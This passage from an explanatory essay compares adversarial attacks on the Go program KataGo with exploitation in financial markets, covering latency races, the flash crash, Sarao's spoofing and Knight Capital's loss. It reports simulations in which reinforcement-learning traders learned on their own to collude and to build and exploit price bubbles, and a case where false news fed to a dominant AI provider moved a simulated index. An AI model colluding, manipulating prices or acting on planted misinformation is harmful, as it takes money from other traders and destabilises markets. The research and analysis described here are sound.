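- Every try ended in a clear win or loss, so the attacker always knew whether it had succeeded.

Removing even one of these can change the outcome a great deal. Suppose the owner of the system with the one-in-10,000 flaw blocks anyone who makes 50 suspicious attempts. An attacker's chance of finding the flaw falls from 99.3% to 0.5%. But if new accounts are free, an attacker who opens 1,000 of them gets 50,000 tries, and the chance returns to 99.3%. Quick repair also limits the damage, because an owner who notices the first failure and fixes the flaw at once loses once instead of 1,000 times.

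These advantages matter more for finding a flaw than for using it. Pelrine had no access to the inner workings of the program on the Go server, and he didn't need a million games against it because the trained attacker had already found the flaw in a public copy of KataGo. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could attack a closed commercial system in the same way, by practising on an open one that shares its weakness. Limits on the number of tries would then protect the closed system much less than the arithmetic suggests.

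Tseng and colleagues mention one defence that they did not test, which is to update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. The attacker would then no longer have a frozen target.

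## How algorithmic traders profit from each other's errors

Stock market attackers face obstacles that attackers of the Go program KataGo did not. Trading firms change their programs often, every practice attempt costs money, and a firm can stop trading if the day is going badly. But many trading firms make part of their profit from other people's mispriced orders, which they can see as soon as the orders appear.

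### The limit order book

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through a *limit order book*, a list of standing offers. Each limit order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better, and it stays in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. Here is a small invented book, with prices in pounds:

| Price | Shares people want to buy | Shares people want to sell |
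|---|---|---|
| 100.20 | | 800 |
| 100.10 | | 300 |
| 99.90 | 500 | |
| 99.80 | 700 | |

The bid is the highest price anyone will pay, here 99.90, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell, here 100.10. The spread is the gap between them. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks. The exchange fills the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

*Liquidity* is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price far. If 300 shares are for sale at 100.10 and another 700 at 100.20, someone who buys all 1,000 at once pays 100.17 on average, rather than the 100.10 they would pay for each of the first 300. *Market makers* supply much of the liquidity by offering to buy and sell at posted prices. A market maker who buys at 99.90 and sells at 100.10 earns 0.20 a share.

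Posting an order at a fixed price is risky because other traders choose when to accept it, and they tend to do so when the price is wrong.

### What better-informed traders cost a market maker

In 1985 Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of how a market maker can avoid losing money when some traders know more than it does. In the simplest version, a share is worth either a high value H or a low value L with equal probability, and the market maker doesn't know which. A fraction a of traders know the value, and they buy if it is H and sell if it is L. The others buy or sell with equal probability for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Competition keeps the market maker's expected profit at zero, so its ask price must equal the share's expected value given that a trader has chosen to buy.

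If the value is high, the next trader buys with probability a + (1 − a)/2, which is (1 + a)/2. If it is low, only an uninformed trader would buy, and the probability is (1 − a)/2. The two values were equally likely beforehand, so after a purchase the probability that the value is high is (1 + a)/2. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a sale:

ask = H × (1 + a)/2 + L × (1 − a)/2

bid = H × (1 − a)/2 + L × (1 + a)/2

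spread = ask − bid = a × (H − L)

If one trader in ten is informed and a share's two possible values are 101 and 99, the ask is 100.10, the bid is 99.90 and the spread is 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. The market maker loses 0.90 a share to each informed trader and gains an average of 0.10 a share from each uninformed trader. There are nine uninformed traders for every informed one, so the market maker breaks even, and the informed traders' profits come from the uninformed traders' losses.

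Suppose the market maker has misjudged the share of informed traders, which is actually two in ten. The market maker then loses 0.2 × 0.90 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10 a share on average on the first trade. Informed traders profit from this error, but it is small and the market maker can correct it. Even in the original example, a single purchase raises the probability of the high value from 50% to 55%, and the market maker moves the quotes up to about 100.00 and 100.20. If people keep buying, the ask climbs towards 101 and informed traders have less to gain.

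### Races for out-of-date prices

A trader can also profit from news that everyone has seen. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago, sell orders for closely related assets elsewhere are briefly too cheap. Their owners hurry to cancel them while other firms hurry to buy. Traders call buying at the outdated price sniping, or latency arbitrage. An exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, so one firm comes first even if they all saw the news at the same instant. If six equally fast firms react and one of them owns the outdated order, the owner has a one in six chance of cancelling in time, while a slow owner has practically no chance.

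Ordinary market data don't show these races, because they record only the trades and cancellations that succeeded, not the attempts that came too late. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a legal request to obtain every message, including failed ones, from the London Stock Exchange for the 350 large companies in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in autumn 2015.

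"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found an average of 537 races a day in each FTSE 100 stock, about one a minute, in which traders competed to take or cancel the same quotes. Most commonly, the winner beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order, so the winning message had reached the exchange slightly after the losing one. Races accounted for about 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume.

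Six firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87%, since they entered so many. Losing costs a sniper very little, because an attempt to buy that arrives too late is cancelled. These six firms took about 80% of the orders taken in races but had posted only about 42% of them, so on balance money flowed to them from everyone else.

The average race was worth a little over half a tick, or about £2. Even at the 90th percentile it was worth only about £7, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner was losing money one second later. These small sums add up because races happen so often. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost other traders about half a basis point (0.005%) of the value they trade, compared with an average spread of just over three basis points. Ending the races, for example by having exchanges collect orders into frequent auctions, would make liquidity about 17% cheaper.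 They estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, though they extrapolate that figure from nine weeks of trading in London.

### Why an ordinary trading error is rarely ruinous

High-frequency traders use programs that react within millionths of a second and hold positions briefly, and they spend heavily to get faster. They are very strong optimizing opponents, yet a typical victim loses £2. In imitation-learning terms, the recoverability parameter is tiny.

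A limit order caps a trader's loss from a pricing error because it covers a fixed number of shares. Suppose a trader offers 300 shares at £100.10 and they turn out to be worth £101. Whoever buys them all gains £270 at the seller's expense, but can't buy any more at that price. The seller can then raise the price, offer fewer shares or leave the market until it calms down, whereas a Go player with a large group in trouble has no similar way to limit the loss.

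An error like this can ruin a firm only if something multiplies it, such as speed. If a faulty program replaces the order at the same wrong price 100 times a second, and buyers keep coming, the firm loses £27,000 a second, or about £1.6 million a minute. Each mistake is small, and the total damage depends almost entirely on how long the program runs before someone or something stops it. The flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's loss in 2012 both involved programs that kept sending orders when they should have stopped.

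Borrowed money also multiplies the losses from errors. If a fund buys £100 million of bonds with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of borrowed money, a 10% fall in the bonds wipes out everything it owns. A fund that borrowed nothing would lose a tenth of its money and could wait for a recovery. The indebted fund may have to sell even before prices fall by 10%, because lenders ask for more security as prices fall and the fund has to raise the cash to provide it. Its sales then lower the price for other funds that borrowed to buy the same bonds.

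The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their borrowing recently helped push up French government borrowing costs, though the effect on other markets was limited. The report adds that during severe market stress, highly indebted traders could amplify price moves and pass losses to the banks that lend to them.

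### Are markets zero-sum?

A single trade is nearly zero-sum. At the end of the day, either the buyer or the seller has gained what the other has lost, and both have paid fees. A latency race, in which firms compete to reach an order first, is somewhat worse than zero-sum. The winner gains at the expense of the order's owner, and firms have also paid for microwave links, undersea cables and premises next to exchanges to win trades that someone else would otherwise have made a few microseconds later.

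But people mostly come to markets for other reasons. Someone who holds a share for 20 years collects dividends from the company's profits, which don't require another trader to lose. Hedging, which means trading to reduce an existing risk, benefits both sides even when the money nets out to zero. Suppose a farmer and a miller agree in spring on £200 a tonne for wheat at harvest. If the market price is then £170, the farmer is £30 a tonne better off than without the deal and the miller £30 worse off. At £230, the reverse is true. Both may still be glad of the contract, because a very low price would have ruined the farmer and a very high one would have ruined the miller.

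The uninformed traders in the spread model are in a similar position. They lose 0.10 a share on average, so they would be foolish to trade for profit, but they can buy or sell immediately, which can be worth far more to them than 0.10.

So the contest over mispriced orders is close to zero-sum, but the market as a whole benefits most of the people who use it. Another difference from Go matters more for AI. The players in a two-player zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating, but in a market with many players, two can both do well at the expense of a third.

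### Simulated AI speculators that learn to cooperate

Conventional trading algorithms follow rules that people wrote. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji on programs that find their own strategies through reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of the estimated gain from each action in each situation. It tries actions, updates the table and gradually settles on those that have earned the most.

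The programs acting as speculators in the first set of experiments had private information about an asset's value. When all speculators trade aggressively on such information, the price adjusts quickly and they reduce one another's profits, so a cartel would trade less aggressively. The programs learned to do the same, though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. When there was little random trading in the market, each program held back because it had learned that if the price moved past a certain threshold, the others would start trading aggressively and everyone's profits would fall. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs held back because a few unlucky results had led them to stop trading aggressively altogether, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, they did not collude.

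The second set gave the programs the ability to plan and put them in a market with trend-followers, investors who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Suppose, for illustration, that an asset's value rises from 100 to 102. The programs buy heavily and push the price to 105. The trend-followers see the rise and buy, which takes the price to 108. The programs sell to them on the way up and on the way back down to 102. Anyone who bought at 108 has then lost 6. Like the player who favours rock in rock-paper-scissors, the trend-followers have a fixed habit that others can exploit.

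This scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a defector. The trained programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price thresholds, again without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles.

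All of these results come from simulations. Goldstein considers them quite credible for real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer, won't behave differently just because it is in a laboratory. But real markets differ from the simulated ones. Real trend-followers can notice that they keep losing and change their habits, and Dou's model constrains the arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing and would normally deflate a bubble. The experiments are good evidence that learning programs can discover manipulation by themselves, but much weaker evidence about how often it would be profitable on a real exchange.

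*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) tried to connect such simulations with real data. It trained three types of trader (herd-followers, manipulators and rational agents) and looked for their patterns in cryptocurrency prices. In the pilot, herd-following was associated with frequent, shallow episodes of market stress, and manipulation with rare, persistent ones. A resemblance between real prices and a trained program's pattern doesn't establish that AI agents, or any particular kind of trader, produced those prices.

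### Losses without an opponent

AI agents might also do damage when many of them follow the same rule at once. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents built on a handful of models manage many people's savings. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of more than 15%. Either rule is reasonable for one client, but when many agents apply it on the same day, their sales lower prices and increase volatility, which triggers more sales.

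In the simplest version of the theory, where each sale moves the price in proportion to its size, the feedback has a compact form. If a fall of 1% leads to sales that lower the price by a further κ%, those sales cause another κ² and so on, and the total is

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ)

The fall grows by a quarter when κ is 0.2, doubles when κ is 0.5, and becomes five times as large when κ is 0.8. Kohli's full simulation assumes that doubling a sale less than doubles its effect on the price, in line with a standard finding about large trades. This assumption kept κ small, and the sell-offs stopped on their own.

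When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading lowered the index by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. That was nearly twice the effect of an older kind of automated adviser with the same market views, which reviewed its clients once a month on staggered dates. Kohli also replayed the returns of 2020, when the simulated index fell by about 40%, and found that agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the agents made the low slightly shallower because they had sold early and bought back before the bottom.

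The market-wide selling came from the agents' shared rules rather than their shared models. Splitting clients evenly among ten AI providers made no measurable difference to it, since differences of opinion mostly move money from one stock to another. Giving agents different thresholds cut the worst-case effect by about half. Also slowing their selling and capping how much they could trade under stress brought the total reduction to 63%.

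The number of providers did matter once one of them was corrupted. When Kohli fed false bad news to the dominant provider, which served 80% of the agents, the index fell by 1.05%. When the same news went to one of ten equal providers, the index fell by 0.19%. Someone planting false information could therefore move a market much more when most of its traders rely on one provider.

These numbers depend on simplifying assumptions. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the market contains only 20 large American stocks. The simulation also leaves out human traders who try to anticipate the agents' sales, and who could make matters better or worse. Kohli notes that data on real trading by such agents do not yet exist at scale.

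### The Bank of England's warnings and the state of live markets

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that are hard to detect, or worsen volatility, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 12 November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning about collusion and volatility again, and also about a threat to the supply of liquidity. Each market maker may choose to stop quoting to protect itself, but anyone who has to sell while they are gone will get a very poor price.

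Two weeks later the full committee took up the subject. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises its concern that agents reacting to similar information could move deposits and investments so fast that banks and regulators have little time to respond, even if every agent does what its owner intended. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, had made a similar point in June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. The Bank's concern is closer to Kohli's simulation than to agents seeking out one trader's weakness, though Hall's remarks about collusion address the latter.

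The committee describes a possibility, and it considers current use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited. The Bank is studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets in a project called Logos. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The survey covered financial firms in general, so perhaps few of these agents trade. The human traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) don't expect agents to replace them soon, partly because an agent might go rogue.

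Latency races have been recorded to the microsecond, but nobody has a comparable record for learning programs. Goldstein points out that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so the absence of known cases of AI collusion on a real exchange is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

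## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's 2012 loss

Two of the most closely studied failures of automated trading involved programs that followed fixed rules and did not learn. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Other traders profited from both events, but people can profit from an error without having caused it or looked for it, so these profits don't show that either event was a game won by a stronger player.

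### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The E-mini's price tends to move slightly before the prices of the shares in the index, so a disruption there spreads quickly to the stock market.

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff's account at length. It mislabels the account's starting time, 2:32 p.m. Eastern, as Central, but its own calculations begin at the correct time.

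Prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further falls. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin identify the company as Waddell & Reed in another paper called *The Flash Crash* (2016). The program was set to target 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

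At first there were enough buyers. They were high-frequency traders, investors who meant to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling the shares in the index, or a fund that tracks it, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:42, and the E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The buy orders left in the book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

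At that moment an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME's computers do this when waiting orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Many such orders are stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next order. During the pause traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and then climbed. Aldrich and colleagues put the full recovery at 2:55, while the regulators' staff say prices were nearly back to their old level by 3:08.

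Some individual shares reached their lowest prices later. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. One Apple share sold for almost $100,000. Absurd prices like these usually come from placeholder quotes, which market makers post without expecting anyone to accept them. These quotes become the best prices available once everybody else has left the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders behind these trades came from private investors.

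### Why the selling rule fed on itself

A seller who uses a program to sell a fixed share of the trading volume assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. This is usually reasonable, but volume counts every trade. If one high-frequency trader buys a contract and sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, the volume rises by three, although nobody has yet bought the contract to keep. The program would then sell faster.

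A simplified calculation illustrates the danger. Suppose other people trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program settles at a steady pace of S contracts a minute, then

S = 0.09 × (B + mS)

which gives

S = 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09m)

In an invented example where B is 20,000, m is 1 if the first buyer keeps each contract, and the program sells about 1,980 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it sells about 3,270, and if ten times, 18,000. Once m exceeds about 11, the program's sales per minute keep rising and never level off. The formula has the same form as the one for savings agents whose sales trigger further sales. The real program averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute up to the pause, so its selling didn't grow without limit. But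 the rule's safety depended on what other traders did with the contracts, which the program did not measure.

The rule also did not depend on price, so the program sold as readily at low prices as at high ones. Most sellers slow down when the price drops, because they would rather wait than accept a bad deal.

CME Group (2010) defended the sale as a genuine hedge and pointed out that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and under 9% of the volume while the program was running. Both percentages compare the sale with trading volume, which was inflated because the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. A more informative comparison is with how much the intermediaries, who buy and sell all day without keeping much, were prepared to hold. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of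 the four days they studied. While prices were falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so other traders, such as arbitrageurs, had to buy most of the difference.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which account was on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded throughout the day but never held a large position, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34% of the trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. They classed the rest of this group, about 190 accounts on a typical day, as market makers.

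The researchers then tested whether either group had changed its behaviour during the crash. For each second, they compared the change in the group's holdings with price changes in that second and the previous 20. They found no significant overall change in this relationship for the high-frequency traders, but it did change for the market makers, both while prices fell and while they rose.

The high-frequency traders contributed to the decline even while keeping to their usual pattern of quick resale. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier in the decline, and prices dropped considerably further. On an ordinary day, plenty of other traders would have absorbed such a sale. With so few buyers left, the high-frequency traders were often selling to one another, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato.

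These traders also accepted other traders' standing offers on normal days. From 3 to 5 May they accounted for about 34% of all such buying, and for 58% in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues see this as a sign that fast traders were exploiting out-of-date prices, much as in the latency races on the London Stock Exchange. They were therefore optimizing opponents of slower traders, but they had been doing this all week, and the data do not suggest that they targeted the fund's program in particular.

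The joint findings and this paper are not independent. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators' staff based part of their account on an early version of the paper. In a separate study, Aldrich and colleagues used the full order book, including orders that never traded, and also found that the fund's sale in a nervous market was enough to explain the crash.

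They supported this conclusion with a simulation in which an ordinary trader and two high-frequency programs took turns at random. If the price fell by two steps over two turns, a high-frequency program sold to every buyer bidding the best price, then offered to buy one step lower. If the price rose by two steps, it did the reverse. Otherwise it behaved like the ordinary trader. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, simulating about 17 minutes of trading per run. They counted a crash, upward or downward, if the price range within a minute exceeded 5% of the starting price. In a second version, they tilted the ordinary trader's orders slightly towards selling to represent the fund.

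| Share of turns taken by the ordinary trader | Runs with a crash, balanced orders | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

The two simulated programs crash the market without searching for each other's weaknesses. Each reacts to a falling price by pushing it down another step, and too few other traders are present to interrupt them. The researchers chose a rule that would produce runaway prices, and they say it does not accurately describe real high-frequency trading. The simulation shows that a crash can happen without an attacker, but not that the flash crash happened in exactly this way.

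### Did the five-second pause end the crash?

People usually credit the pause with the recovery, and the timing supports them, but Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed, and that the normal link between the E-mini and the shares did not return until about 2:55.

The researchers suspect that a fault in the public price feed played a part. From 2:42:45, late reports of some off-exchange trades appeared among current ones, so the price of a fund tracking the index seemed to jump back and forth. The delay grew to 90 seconds, the point at which the rules required late reports to be labelled. On the 33 other days they sampled, at most one quarter-second interval a day had a price gap of more than 50 cents, compared with 878 on 6 May.

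It makes sense for a trading program to stop quoting when it lacks a reliable current price. If that is why buyers left, they left because of bad data and came back when the data improved. But the heavy trading may itself have delayed the price reports, in which case the bad data was just another symptom of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that the trading pause may have been needed to fix the data feed.

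### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from home in the United Kingdom, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. A large sell order can make other traders think the price is about to fall, and if they sell, it does fall. The spoofer profits by making real trades at the distorted price.

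The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), a criminal complaint sworn by an FBI agent, describes how Sarao did this. In June 2009 he asked a software company for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. His final program placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost nobody could accept them. Meanwhile, Sarao repeatedly sold contracts and bought them back at slightly lower prices.

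On 6 May the program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern. It started with five orders of 600 contracts each, and Sarao added a sixth at about 2:13. Together they made up between 20% and 29% of all sell orders in the book, and by the end they were nearly as large as all buy orders combined. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times and cancelled them at 2:40:12 without selling any contracts through them. Between 1:33 and 2:45 Sarao also placed 135 smaller false orders by another method and cancelled 132 of them. He made about $879,000 that day.

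Sarao was clearly an opponent who searched for weaknesses. Many traders and programs treat the order book as evidence of what other people want to buy and sell, and he had found an easy way to fake that evidence. Like the ring that beat KataGo, the trick worked repeatedly. Analysts examined almost 400 days on which he traded between 2010 and 2014 and found the trick on about 63% of them.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. He also admitted contributing to the extreme order book imbalance on 6 May, and a court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). After prosecutors praised his help in catching other cheats, a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for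 spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

Sarao's guilt doesn't establish that he caused the crash. The authorities reasoned that his orders worsened the imbalance between sellers and buyers, and that this imbalance helped drive buyers away. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor who analyzed the trading for the government, supported the first claim. In the passage quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, he concludes that the orders contributed to conditions "that the regulators say led to" the loss of liquidity. The second claim therefore rests on the regulators' own findings.

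Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the guilty plea, tested whether orders so far from the best price affect later prices. Using 34 days of data, they estimated that adding 2,400 contracts, the typical size of Sarao's false orders, at the levels where he placed them lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. The market fell by about 500 basis points, or 5%, in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. The estimated effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, as they note would happen if Sarao had simply been busy on a day when prices were falling for other reasons. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and think that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

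Matt Levine, a financial columnist quoted in MoneyWeek's *‘Flash Crash’ trader*, raised a simpler objection, asking why Sarao did not cause a dozen flash crashes if his trading caused one and he kept it up for most of the next five years. Sarao's earnings support this objection. On 4 May 2010, a day without a crash, he made about $877,000, almost exactly as much as on 6 May. He didn't need a crash to make money from his method and seems to have gained little from this one.

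Neither objection clears Sarao completely. An average over 34 days could miss an effect that appears only when buyers are scarce. Levine's point shows that the false orders weren't enough to crash the market by themselves, but they could still have helped cause a crash under the right conditions. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that some programs tracked orders deeper in the book and withdrew in response to them. But Sarao's admission adds little to the evidence about the cause, because he knew what he had done with his own orders but had no special knowledge of their effect on everyone else. It seems most likely that he was exploiting other traders on the afternoon of the crash and was, at most, one contributor to it.

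### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight's failure is easier to reconstruct because the fault was within one company. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Part of that trading went through SMARS, a program that took an order from another part of Knight's system and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg contained a counter that made it stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS, which left Power Peg unable to stop. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move.

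This did no harm for seven years, because nothing switched Power Peg on. Then Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for private investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

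The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on the day of the loss, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were filled, but this information never reached SMARS.

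Senior staff soon saw huge positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not automatically stop trading. Knight's main monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new positions had come from.

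Knight's staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old code, and further orders set off Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing a recent change is often a sensible response to a sudden failure, but in this case it made the problem worse.

By the time Knight stopped SMARS, about 45 minutes after the market opened, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and, in other stocks, sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The average loss per trade was only about $115, but the losses added up because SMARS kept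 repeating the error, as with the wrongly priced limit order that a faulty program keeps replacing.

Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million. Staff had left test data in one of its systems after a weekend exercise, and the system used it to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders. KataGo's developers had trouble with narrow repairs because attackers kept looking for the next variation, but Knight's next failure happened without anyone looking for it.

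### Who gained and what they might have noticed

| | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| What kept trading | A program that followed volume and ignored price | A program that had lost its counter |
| Time until it stopped or paused | About 13 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| What stopped it | An automatic five-second pause, though its role is disputed | Knight's staff |
| Who gained | Traders who bought near the bottom; also Sarao, by about $879,000 | Traders who dealt with Knight at prices its orders had distorted |
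| What people recovered | Most prices returned within half an hour, and exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades | Knight had to bear the loss of over $460 million |

After the market index recovered from the flash crash, investors who had held their shares all day were roughly where they would have been without it, but those who had sold at the bottom were left with a lasting loss unless the price was bad enough for the exchange to cancel the trade. The SEC found that Knight's trades gave some other traders better prices and others worse ones. Knight made more than half of all the trades in 37 of the stocks, and the price of each moved by over 10%.

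Both malfunctioning programs could have detected the problem from readily available information. The fund's program could have checked the price or the number of buy orders, which anyone in the market could see. SMARS could have compared its outgoing orders with its incoming ones, a check the SEC faulted Knight for lacking. The high-frequency traders could also see the buyers disappearing, but this would not have made them behave better, because an empty order book gives each trader a reason to sell before the others do.

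Sarao's false orders were much harder to recognise because he took trouble to make them look real. An opponent has a motive to hide the kind of evidence that accidents tend to leave in plain view. Other traders couldn't see who had placed an order, and an order that is later cancelled looks the same as any other while it is in the book. The exchange could see more, and in March 2010 CME alerted Sarao's broker after 1,613 messages in five minutes had reported that an order was no longer in the book. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, CME reminded him about earlier conduct and said it expected traders to place orders in good faith.

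### Exploitation or missing controls?

Both events can reasonably be seen as adversarial. Markets are full of fast traders who look for mispriced orders, trading is close to zero-sum in the short run, and nobody voluntarily returned Knight's money. On this view, the fund and Knight blundered against strong opponents and suffered the usual losses.

Knight would have lost heavily even if no other trader had been looking for errors. Suppose a share costs $10 and Knight's program keeps buying from people who have simply posted offers. It uses up the cheapest offers first, then the more expensive ones, until it is paying $11. If it pays $10.50 on average and the price returns to $10 when it stops, Knight has lost 50 cents a share. Alert traders may well have made the loss worse by raising their prices once they noticed that the buying did not stop, but the SEC attributed the loss to Knight's own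 controls. Likewise, the fund's program would have pushed the price down by selling without regard to price, even if every buyer had been acting in good faith.

KataGo's attackers, by contrast, steered it into positions that it handled badly. Nobody did this to Knight. Its own staff left the server out of the update, and orders from its ordinary customers set off the fault. In the flash crash, Sarao did steer other traders into a situation that suited him, but he was trying to gain a few price steps at a time, and his part in the larger fall remains uncertain.

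Out of self-interest, some of the other traders deepened the flash crash by selling quickly, and some helped end it by buying because prices had become so low. A Go opponent never has a reason to rescue a group in trouble, but in a market, a bad enough price attracts people who make money by correcting it, provided they can work out what is happening and have the cash to act.

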